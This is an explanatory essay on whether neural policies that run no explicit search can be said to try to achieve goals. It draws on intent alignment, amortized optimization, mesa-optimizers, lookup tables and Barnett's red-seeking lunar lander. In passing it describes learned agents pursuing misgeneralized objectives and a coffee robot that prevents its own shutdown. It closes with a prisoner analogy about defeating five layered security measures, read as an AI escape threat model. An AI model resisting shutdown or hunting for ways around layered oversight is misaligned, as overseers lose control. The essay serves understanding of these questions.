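# Whether neural policies that run no explicit search can be said to try to achieve goals

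## Amortized policies and the word "trying" in definitions of alignment

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. In Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, the term covers both lookup tables and procedures that run a long search before every move. In much of today's AI, the policy is a neural network. It takes in numbers describing the observation, transforms them through a fixed series of layers, and outputs numbers describing an action. This computation is called a forward pass. Explicit search is a procedure that lists several possible actions, works out where each would lead and picks the best. The network's programmers wrote no such procedure into the forward pass.

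Such a network can still play a game well or walk a simulated robot across a room, and people who watch it readily say that it is trying to win or trying to reach the door. Whether this is literally true matters for AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to act as people intend, because one of the best-known definitions of alignment uses the word "trying". The definition applies to a network that runs no search only if such a network can try to do things, and in that case there should be some way to find out what it is trying to do.

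### A robot in a corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger on square 5. The robot can step left or right. It loses 0.1 points for each step and earns 1 point for reaching the charger, which ends the run. The best policy is simply to go right, which makes it easy to compare two ways of arriving at it.

Model-free reinforcement learning can learn the route to the charger from reward alone. As the robot wanders, the learning algorithm keeps a running estimate of the points still to come for each square and direction. On square 3, the estimates eventually settle at 0.8 for a step right and 0.6 for a step left, because reaching the charger takes two steps if the robot starts by going right and four if it starts by going left. The robot goes right because 0.8 is the larger number. It does not store the information that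 a step right from square 3 leads to square 4.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns that information, a model of what each action leads to. A robot on square 3 can run "right, right" and "left, left" through its model, add up the points for each, and take the plan with the higher total.

If the charger is then moved to square 1, the model-based robot replans and turns left as soon as its model includes the new position. The model-free robot keeps driving right until enough unrewarded runs have lowered its old estimates. Animals with a strong habit persist in a similar way.

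### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) puts this contrast in more general terms for people who work on alignment. Millidge distinguishes direct optimization, which solves for the best response afresh in each situation, from amortized optimization, which learns a function from situations to responses and then only evaluates it. "Amortized" here means that the computation is spread out. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), the usage began in variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly.

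Millidge writes out the distinction for a problem of that family. There is a data point $x$, and the task is to find the parameters $\theta$ of the distribution that best accounts for it. The direct method is

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(\theta; x)\ \|\ p(x,\theta)\,\big]$$

In words: for this particular $x$, find the $\theta$ that brings the approximation $q$ as close as possible to the target $p$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When the next $x$ arrives, the work starts again from nothing. The amortized method is

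$$\phi^*_{\text{amortized}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\theta^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\,\big]$$

Amortized optimization starts with a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of problems $x$ and their solutions $\theta^*$. Training adjusts the weights $\phi$ of a function $f$ to minimize the average difference, measured by the loss $L$, between its outputs and the solutions. After training, producing an answer to a new problem takes one evaluation of $f$, which for a neural network is one forward pass. Unlike direct optimization, which adjusts an answer itself, amortized optimization adjusts the weights that will produce all the answers, and does so only during training.

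The amortized formula fits learning from labeled examples better than it fits learning from reward, because nobody hands a robot the correct action for each square. Millidge acknowledges the gap and notes that reinforcement learning has to make do with stand-ins, such as the running estimates in the corridor. An earlier paper handles this more neatly. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, write both objectives in terms of reward, with no ready-made solutions in either. Without the probabilistic apparatus (their version also rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random), and with $J(a;s)$ for how well action $a$ turns out in situation $s$, the pair looks like this:

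$$\text{direct: } a^*(s) = \arg\max_a J(a;s) \qquad \text{amortized: } \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[J(f_\phi(s);s)\big]$$

Amos counts training as amortization whether the network copies known solutions or learns from the objective's score. The same tutorial's distinction between fully amortized and semi-amortized models matters more for the word "trying". A fully amortized model maps a problem to a solution without accessing the objective, while a semi-amortized model does access it, usually over several rounds of improvement. Most reinforcement learning policies are fully amortized because that makes them faster. In one of Amos's examples, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits, the amortized part took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

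The reward shapes the weights during training and plays no part in any later forward pass. A fully amortized policy could still have a goal, because Amos's definition concerns only what the network can access from outside, and training may have built something inside the weights that functions as an objective. Whether it has in a given network is an empirical question.

Millidge expects the two kinds of optimizer to behave differently and therefore to carry different risks. Given unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem, even if that solution is very unlike its past behavior. An amortized optimizer converges on the best statistical summary of the solutions in its training data. For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games. Millidge infers that amortized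 systems will mostly stay near their past behavior and are probably safer. This inference assumes that the learned function contains no direct optimizer of its own, and a postscript to the essay leaves open the possibility that it does contain one. Millidge thought the fixed length of a forward pass made powerful search inside a network hard to implement, but was "pretty uncertain" about all of this.

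In practice, systems mix amortized and direct optimization. The Go program AlphaGo ran a search guided by learned networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. Semi-amortized models start from a learned guess and improve it with a few steps of ordinary optimization on the case at hand. With language models, a developer can train the model on a reward model's scores and take its first answer, or skip that training, sample many answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, or do both. Millidge counts a language model's written chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization, spread over many forward passes that are each amortized.

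The distinction also doesn't coincide exactly with the one between model-free and model-based learning. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, says that the two map onto each other "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)". Even the model-free robot in the corridor compares two numbers before it moves. On a strict reading, that is a search over two candidates, though it looks no steps ahead and relies on scores computed during training. Millidge and colleagues also describe a type of system that hardly anyone had built, which learns to output a whole sequence of actions at once without doing any planning. They compare it to the fixed action patterns of animals.

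### What it takes to try to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, defined alignment in terms of what an AI is "trying" to do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He still used this wording in a 2021 interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, under the more specific name of intent alignment.

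Christiano's definition is modeled on a human assistant who does their best for an employer. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or even, in one of Christiano's examples, build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant unaligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose A goes to the store to buy apples because A thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts A as aligned. In philosophers' terms, A is trying to do what H wants *de dicto*, under the description "what H wants", but not *de re*, since H actually wants oranges and A is not trying to get any.

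On the de dicto reading, as Carlsmith (2022) explains it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, A must have something like a hypothesis about what H wants and must act on that hypothesis. An AI that merely wants the same things as H does not qualify. Neither does a network that steers a figure through a maze, because its observations include no operator about whom it could form a hypothesis. Christiano allows that if an assistant cannot recognize or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with H. One can still ask the more modest question of whether simple networks are trying to bring about anything at all, and the full definition presupposes an answer to it.

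Christiano does not supply one. He calls his own definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply a concept like "motive" to an AI system. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective that its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it is wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximize it. Likewise, engineers may have rewarded the corridor robot for reaching a charger, but this does not establish that the robot aims to charge. Three years later, Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, still knew of no mathematical way to define what it is for an AI to try to do something. They added that asking the system itself would not be enough, because nobody would know whether to trust its answer.

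One can make the definition exact by borrowing from decision theory, where a utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much someone values it. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected utility for the operator, and computes the expectation with its own beliefs:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P_A(s \mid a)\, U_H(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible outcome, $P_A(s \mid a)$ is the probability the AI gives to $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $U_H(s)$ is the value of $s$ to the operator.

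The fruit example fits this formula if the AI can be wrong about the operator's tastes. Let $U_H$ be 1 if H gets the preferred fruit and 0 otherwise, and suppose the AI thinks it 80 percent likely that H prefers apples. Apples then score 0.8 and oranges 0.2, so the AI buys apples. If H actually prefers oranges, the mistake is entirely in $P_A$. An AI whose utility is 1 whenever it buys apples, whatever H likes, would also buy apples. The two AIs act differently only after learning that H prefers oranges. The first AI's probability that H prefers apples drops to, say, 5 percent, so oranges score 0.95 and it switches, while the second keeps buying apples.

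The decision theorist Abram Demski has raised two difficulties for this scheme. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski (2018) calls it "optimizing human utility according to AI beliefs" and argues that it is not the same as doing what the human would want. Suppose the AI expects a plan to go very well, the humans expect it to go very badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that follows the formula carries out the plan against the humans' wishes, even if it knows their utility function perfectly. It then satisfies the formal version of Christiano's sentence but not the sentence itself. Demski would rather have the AI approximate the choice that looks best by the humans' own beliefs.

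Demski's other difficulty is that behavior is not enough evidence to determine what an agent believes and wants. If the shopping AI keeps buying apples after it hears about the oranges, it may give the news almost no credence, or it may not care what happens if the news is true. Behavior can rule out many combinations of belief and desire, as the switch to oranges did, but a result that Demski credits to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker implies that an agent's choices, even hypothetical ones, do not fix its probabilities and utilities uniquely.

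Both the sentence and the formula thus require a fact about what a policy aims at, separable from what it knows and how capable it is. The appeal of intent alignment depends on this separation. Kenton and colleagues say that an intent-aligned agent that gets something wrong will do so by mistake and not out of malice, which is reassuring only if someone can tell the two apart. A direct optimizer is built with separate parts. It has a function that scores outcomes, a model that predicts them, and a search of a certain depth, and an engineer can inspect each for faults. An amortized policy has only weights, which are not divided into these parts. When the corridor robot drives right although the charger is now on the left, one could say that it aims at the charger and is mistaken about where the charger is, that it aims at the right-hand end of the corridor, or that it aims at nothing and simply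 goes right. Its behavior in the original corridor is consistent with all three.

An explicit objective does not settle every question about what a program is trying to do. For example, a program might infer a reward function from a person's behavior, using poor assumptions about how people behave, and then maximize that function. People could disagree about whether it is trying to serve the person but is wrong about what the person wants, or is pursuing something else altogether.

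### Search, behavior and the intentional stance

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings, not its behavior. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no optimization algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. The paper also holds that plants are not "trying" to achieve anything, since they carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

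Training a neural network is itself a search through possible weights, so the paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion it selects by the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it uses to choose among its outputs is its mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective is reaching a door, but an agent with the mesa-objective of reaching something red would earn just as much reward, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. After training, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective, which provides a mechanism for the problem Christiano warned about.

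If "what the system is trying to do" means its mesa-objective, then a policy without internal search is not trying to do anything, and intent alignment does not apply to it. Hubinger and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Their ultimate concern is the coherent pursuit of an objective, and they write in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. Other researchers have since disputed the definition itself, in an argument about a lunar lander.

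The same paper has a looser notion, the behavioral objective, that requires no search. A system's behavioral objective is what its behavior appears to optimize, or more precisely, what a perfect method for inferring rewards from behavior would recover. The drawback is that everything has one. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger nevertheless used this notion a year later in a definition that Carlsmith quotes. Under that definition, an agent is intent aligned if a policy that perfectly pursued the agent's behavioral objective would be aligned with humans. This cleverly separates aim from competence, since it judges the agent by what a flawless pursuer of the same objective would do. The definition works only when the agent's behavior points to a single objective worth stating.

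The philosopher Daniel Dennett had by then been defending a third approach for decades. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) examines systems whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, a way of predicting that Dennett calls the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for AI researchers, quotes his description of the method. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, in which one predicts that an object, such as an alarm clock, will do what its designer built it to do.

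Whether something is an intentional system is then a practical matter. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) reproduces a passage in which Dennett holds that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them, whether or not any computer really has thoughts or desires. Elsewhere he went further and argued that any system we can predict well using the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On that view, a network that runs no search can have goals as real as anyone's, provided that ascribing them lets us predict what it does.

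Much then depends on what counts as predicting well. Comments under *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggest requiring the ascribed beliefs and goals to predict behavior in situations unlike those already observed, since fitting a story to past behavior is too easy. The comments also include the objection that, although the stance may capture what people mean by agency, arguments about AI risk need something more, such as knowledge of the mechanism.

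Four tests for whether a policy is trying to achieve something come out of these positions and out of research on animal learning:

- Internal search: does the network itself generate candidate actions or plans, score them against an objective and choose a high scorer?
- Prediction in new situations: does ascribing a goal to the policy correctly predict what it does in circumstances that played no part in choosing the ascription?
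- Response to a change in value: when an outcome that the policy used to work for becomes worthless to it, does it stop working for that outcome without further training?
- A goal representation that steers action: is there some state inside the network that encodes a goal, such that altering this state redirects the behavior to match?

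## A lookup table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe

The simplest policy to try these tests on is a lookup table, which lists one action for every situation and does no computation beyond finding the right row. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, compares such a table with a program that searches. Both play tic-tac-toe perfectly and make identical moves, but Shah's intuition is that only the searching program is "goal-driven".

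The searching program uses minimax. It plays out every possible continuation of the game, on the assumption that each player will pick the move that is best for them. A finished game scores $r = 1$ if X has won, $-1$ if O has won and 0 for a draw. The value of any position $s$ is then

$$V(s)=\begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_m V(s+m) & \text{if X is to move}\\ \min_m V(s+m) & \text{if O is to move}\end{cases}$$

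where $s+m$ is the position after move $m$. When the program plays X, it takes the move with the highest value.

It is X's turn in the following position. The squares are numbered from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, and only the empty squares show their numbers.

```
X X 3
X O 6
O 8 O
```

X has three possible moves. The middle column below gives each move's value under the usual rule, and the right-hand column gives its value if three in a row loses the game.

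| X's move | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | X completes the top row and wins: 1 | X completes the top row and loses: −1 |
| 6 | O wins by taking 3 or 8: −1 | O must take 3 or 8, and either completes a line: 1 |
| 8 | O wins by taking 3: −1 | O takes 6, which leaves X only 3: −1 |

Under the usual rule, every move except 3 loses, so minimax takes 3, and the table's entry for this position is also 3. Under the reversed rule, minimax recalculates and takes 6, after which O cannot avoid losing. The table's entry is still 3, so X loses immediately. Shah writes that the table will now lose "against any opponent with half a brain".

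Shah concludes that ascribing a goal to an agent means predicting what it will do in circumstances nobody has tried yet. An agent is goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. Arguments about AI risk depend on such predictions. For example, one argument holds that a robot sent to fetch coffee will stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. This follows only if the robot will do whatever gets the coffee, including things it has never needed to do before.

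### What the reversed rule tests

The comparison is slightly uneven because Shah's minimax player receives the position and the rules of the game, including the new rule, while the table receives only the position. If a programmer had written the usual winning condition into the minimax code and not updated it, minimax would also take 3 and lose.

The comparison is fairer if the table's input includes the rule. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions, and a table for both rules needs at most 39,366 rows. For the position above, the row for the usual rule contains a 3 and the row for the reversed rule contains a 6. This larger table plays both games perfectly, so reversing the rule no longer distinguishes it from minimax.

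A third rule would separate the table from the minimax program again. Suppose any collection of three-square groups can count as the winning ones. There are 84 such groups, which makes $2^{84}$ or about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible rules, and a table that covered them all would need roughly $4 \times 10^{29}$ rows. The minimax program stays the same length and reads the rule as a list of 84 yes-or-no entries. So Shah's point still holds, but the example shows something slightly different from what it seemed to show, which is that a table can't extend what it does to new cases by itself. It can handle a case only if someone has already written a row for it, and then the case isn't really new.

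The reversal also fails to rule out that the table's goal is simply to get three in a row, whether or not that wins. A player with that goal would also take 3 in the reversed game and lose. Testing for this goal requires changing something other than the rule, such as making square 3 unavailable. A minimax player that still uses the usual rule and knows which squares are available takes 8 and draws, because if X took 6, O would win with 8. The table has no row for a board with a closed square, and if someone enters the square as empty, the table returns 3, which X cannot play. The goal of getting three in a row therefore predicts the table's behavior no better than the goal of winning did.

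### Every policy maximizes something

One could still say that the table's goal is to make the moves in the table. Shah calls this a "weird complicated goal" that perhaps shouldn't count. If it does count, then everything has a goal. Take any policy $\pi$, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

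The policy $\pi$ earns 1 at every step and no policy can earn more, so $\pi$ maximizes $U_\pi$. The table maximizes its own version of this function even while losing the reversed game. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches, and Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. The triviality problem is that if having a goal means maximizing some utility function, saying that a policy has a goal doesn't rule out any behavior.

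One repair is to restrict what counts as a goal. Shah wants "human well-being" to count, but not a particular policy or "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admits to having no theory of where to draw the line. Requiring goals to concern outcomes and not the agent's own moves isn't enough. A utility function could assign 1 to every final board that can arise when the table plays X, and 0 to all other boards. The table would then score 1 in every game, whatever O does, so it would perfectly maximize a utility function that mentions only outcomes. The objection to this "goal" is that nobody could state it without first working out everything the table does.

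In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as maximizing expected utility. For a robot that only twitches, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the whole world and then calculates that twitching scores highest, so by this definition the robot has no goal. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Fernandez compares a utility function that can be made to fit any behavior to the theory that "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it", which also fits any event after it has happened but predicts none in advance.

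In large games, a lookup table is enormously longer than a description of its goal. A tic-tac-toe table takes up less than 10 kilobytes at half a byte per row, which is enough to name one of nine squares. Shah's essay calls it a "giant lookup table", though Shah concedes in the comments that "it's not that giant". Chess has something like $10^{44}$ legal positions, too many for anyone to build a table with a row for each. "Play to win at chess" describes that table very briefly. The rules of chess and a plain minimax search fit into a few kilobytes, although the search would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe.

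By Fernandez's length criterion, however, the perfect tic-tac-toe table is probably goal-directed. The table contains minimax's moves, and a minimax program is much shorter than 10 kilobytes, so the shortest program that predicts the table is probably a minimax program plus a convention for choosing between equally good moves. A table of random moves would not be goal-directed, because no program much shorter than the table could predict it. The criterion therefore depends on a pattern in the listed moves, regardless of how the moves are produced, and a table that meets it may not continue the pattern when the rule changes.

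Shah's reply to Fernandez raised a different objection, to a looser version of the criterion under which a system seems goal-directed to someone if that is their best model of it. Many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Perhaps people ascribe a goal to a thing when they don't know how it works. The 2018 essay gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game *Dota 2* by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict that it will cope badly with tricks that never came up in training, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible. That prediction doesn't follow from "It is trying to win." Other researchers have since developed numerical measures of how well a goal predicts a policy's actions.

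### The maker's goal and Block's machine

The obvious way to fill in the table is to run minimax on every position and record the answers. The table is then a small example of amortization, because another program did the search before the game started. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that creating the table, or even just specifying it, therefore involves goal-directed behavior. Shah agreed that selecting this behavior from all the possible ones requires some goal, but added that the goal need not be inside the AI system.

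*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), describes a similar division of labor. Block argues that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is not just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each further sentence. The machine can hold any hour-long conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

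Block concludes that two systems could match in everything they do and would do while only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. He calls this view psychologism. By his rough estimate, the list would contain $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He thinks this doesn't weaken the argument, because a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

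The paper is about intelligence, not goals, but Block says in a footnote that the machine has no mental states at all, which would mean it can't want anything. He writes elsewhere that the motions of throwing something could, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get ants off, which bears directly on trying.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because its intelligence belongs to its makers. In another footnote, he says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers anywhere. He also thinks a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, as children are, whatever they owe to their parents. Christiano's warning about training objectives rests on the same distinction between how a system was made and how it works, since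 training selects a network's weights much as minimax selected the table's rows.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks that Block's machine seems stupid because of how people picture it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) starts from a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and has whatever mental states such a program can have. Programmers sometimes speed up a loop by unrolling it, or writing out its repetitions one after another, which doesn't change what the program does. Because the conversation lasts only an hour and the judge can type only finitely many things, repeating mechanical steps of this kind eventually reduces the program to a tree of if-statements, with a branch for everything the judge might type. McDermott estimates that the tree has about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes and shows that it is equivalent to Block's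 table. He argues that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too, because he sees no plausible step at which they would vanish.

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that nothing changes along the way, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald. In tic-tac-toe, we can identify what gets lost. Unrolling minimax for a fixed winning rule produces the ordinary table, which plays the same moves as the program. But the program stored its winning condition in one place and checked it at the end of every line of play, and the table contains no such condition. McDermott's steps preserve behavior only for the inputs that were possible at the start, which did not include a new winning rule.

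### Whether behavior is enough

In 2020 another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, took the opposite side from Block, arguing that goal-directedness depends only on behavior. If two systems act alike in every environment, they are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a huge table and the other a little person. Shimi reasoned that people want to know whether an AI is goal-directed in order to predict whether it will be safe and useful, which depends only on what it does. Reading its source code may be the only practical way to work out what it will do, so the code matters as evidence, but it doesn't belong in the definition of goal-directedness.

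This view conflicts less with Shah's example than it seems to, because Shimi means a system's complete behavior. Minimax and the ordinary table behave differently once the rule changes, so they can also differ in goal-directedness. The disagreement with Block is over pairs that never behave differently, such as minimax and the table with $4 \times 10^{29}$ rows. Some of Shimi's readers doubted that such a table should affect how we define goal-directedness at all, since no one will ever encounter one.

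They also objected to the argument from prediction. People want to know whether someone is angry partly to predict whether that person will throw a punch, but anger is an inner state that a person can hide or fake. It causes behavior but is not itself behavior, and the same may be true of having a goal. Shimi conceded that the argument probably failed. A year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called the earlier writing confused and denied being a behaviorist, pointing out that Dennett's intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires. Shimi still put behavior first, arguing that even a structural definition would be interesting only because systems with that structure behave in a certain way.

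In practice, nobody sees a system's complete behavior. *Behavior versus structure* gives this as the main reason to look inside, since a system that acts like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas one with the structure of an agent will. The table plays the ordinary game perfectly, but under the reversed rule it completes three in a row and loses. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them. This is easy with the table and the minimax program. Swapping the program's scores for winning and losing changes its moves to suit the new rule in every position where they need to change, while changing one entry in the table changes one move.

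In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find problems with both behavioral and mechanistic methods of measuring goal-directedness and conclude that nobody can measure it objectively. Even so, the ordinary table is clearly not trying to win, though its maker may have been. It runs no search and contains no goal that anyone could edit. Assuming that it aims to win gives wrong predictions of its moves once the rule changes, and it keeps completing lines after they have become worthless. A trained network is harder to judge. It usually has far too few weights to store a separate answer for every situation it handles, so it must rely on regularities that many situations share, and good play alone is not enough to tell whether one of those regularities works like a winning condition.

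## The red-seeking lunar lander and the definition of a mesa-optimizer

In January 2020 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett described an imaginary agent that is less rigid than a lookup table but doesn't plan. It plays a lunar lander game, where the task is to land a small craft on a pad, and it steers by three if-then rules. If red ground is to its left, it runs its left thruster at 45 percent power and its right thruster at 50. If the red ground is to its right, it swaps the two numbers. If the red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35 percent and sinks. It keeps checking where the red ground is and applying the matching rule until it lands.

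Barnett imagined that reinforcement learning had produced these rules. In this game, a landing pad is a patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training also happened to be red. The lander is then deployed in a place where the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, and it flies to the crater and lands neatly.

Hubinger and colleagues had used nearly the same failure, in a maze with red doors, to explain mesa-optimizers. Barnett's lander ends up in the wrong place just as competently, but it is not a mesa-optimizer because it has no internal objective and does not rank actions.

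A month earlier, Barnett (2019) had made the same point in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* with a small feedforward network, which passes information from input to output without loops. The network controls an agent that moves around a maze of keys and chests and earns reward by opening chests. Chests need keys, so heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, and the network could learn to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then go to it. In a maze with many keys and hardly any chests, the agent would go on gathering keys it couldn't use. Barnett says the only selection happens at the end, when the agent takes whichever action has the largest output, though an onlooker might think it was comparing plans by how many keys each would collect.

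Even that final step makes the definition hard to apply. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, thought one might plausibly call a DQN agent an optimizer but not a PPO agent, and said he was "quite confused" about it. A DQN agent estimates the future reward for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, like the robot in the corridor. PPO usually trains a network to output action probabilities directly, though the two agents could make identical moves.

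Barnett's agents were thought experiments, though researchers have since trained game agents that fail in the same way. The lander is a useful example because we can read its whole program. If we assume it is heading for red ground, we can predict where it will land on terrain it has never encountered. If a gust blows it past the crater, the red ground is then on its other side, so a different rule applies and it turns back. The prediction fails in harder cases because the program has no rules for flying around a ridge or choosing between two red patches.

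Unlike the tic-tac-toe table, the rules also contain at least a crude representation of a goal that steers action. If a programmer changes "red" to "blue" in all three conditions, the lander will fly to the blue pad from wherever it starts. A trained network might not store the color anywhere so easy to edit. The lander does badly on the test of a change in value, however, because it will keep flying to red ground after red ground has become worthless.

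Barnett first described the lander as mistaken about what counts as a landing pad, then withdrew this as anthropomorphic. The lander was right about where the red ground was, and one could equally say that its goal was different from its makers'. Barnett concluded that if the failure isn't a false belief, nobody should expect the agent to correct itself as it learns more about the world.

### A switch between objectives

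Because a lander with three rules poses little threat, Barnett sketched a far more capable system of the same kind, which recognizes what state the world is in and runs a matching subroutine, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". Some of the subroutines may search, but the outer program that chooses among them does not. In Barnett's example, the outer program causes the failure by mistaking one state of the world for another and competently running the wrong subroutine.

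Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied in the comments. Filan (2021) described him as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit. Hubinger thought Barnett had described ordinary optimization in which a switch statement (code that picks one of several branches) sets the objective, and that such an agent fits the mesa-optimizer framework well enough. He accepted that simple agents like the lander could keep their skills while going after the wrong thing, but he thought an agent needed optimization to become robust enough to be seriously dangerous, though he was "pretty uncertain about that".

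Barnett asked what the objective was supposed to be. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say that they maximize the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer where it lands tails, but we could also just say that they follow a rule with two cases. Hubinger saw nothing unnatural in an objective with separate pieces. He argued that a fixed switch is easy to interpret, and that most of the difficulty in understanding such an agent would still be in the optimization. Barnett answered that an objective made of special cases explains nothing, and that one might as well say a calculator maximizes the probability of printing whatever its source code makes it print.

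This is the triviality problem again, and how serious it is depends on the agent. "Become a doctor" covers years of applications, exams and night shifts that the person has to work out, so an objective made of two such pieces still predicts a great deal. Hubinger seems to be right in this case. For the lander, an objective with one piece for each thruster setting would only repeat the rules, as Barnett says. But one short description, that the lander goes to red ground, predicts its landings without mentioning the thrusters.

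The question mattered in practice to Barnett and Hubinger because, if a dangerous network has an explicit objective, engineers can try to find it in the weights and check whether it is the right one. Barnett expected this method to fail on agents made of nested special cases, because they would have no explicit objective to find. Hubinger worried more about agents whose objectives keep changing in response to their own optimization, and he thought humans might be examples.

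### Three prisoners

Barnett's other argument against the definition concerned humans. They are the standard example of mesa-optimizers, since evolution selected them for reproductive fitness and they pursue other things, but Barnett doubted that they meet the definition. A person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so most of the effort goes into coming up with them. The brain may also have no explicit objective for comparing them. If humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, other things could be too.

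Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objected that terrorists planning an attack surely search through plans for one that scores high on an objective. Dai also asked why an objective stored in the connections of a neural network shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett replied that "explicit" must mean that the information is easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very hard. He granted that some deliberation fits the definition but said that most of what people do, such as walking around or talking to others, does not.

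Another commenter answered with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, and she eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her break out. Carol reads, works and socializes, and has no plan to escape, though she would walk out if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for the remaining hour. He spends half of that hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and the other half thinking hard in his cell.

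Bob's character is much more like Carol's, but for the purpose of designing a prison he is much more like Alice. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time, all five fail together with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, so Carol stays inside with probability 99.999 percent. That calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he will look for a situation in which all five fail at once. Alice will find one sooner, but not enormously sooner. The commenter concluded that a small amount of explicit optimization for a bad goal is enough to make a system dangerous, even if most of its behavior has another explanation.

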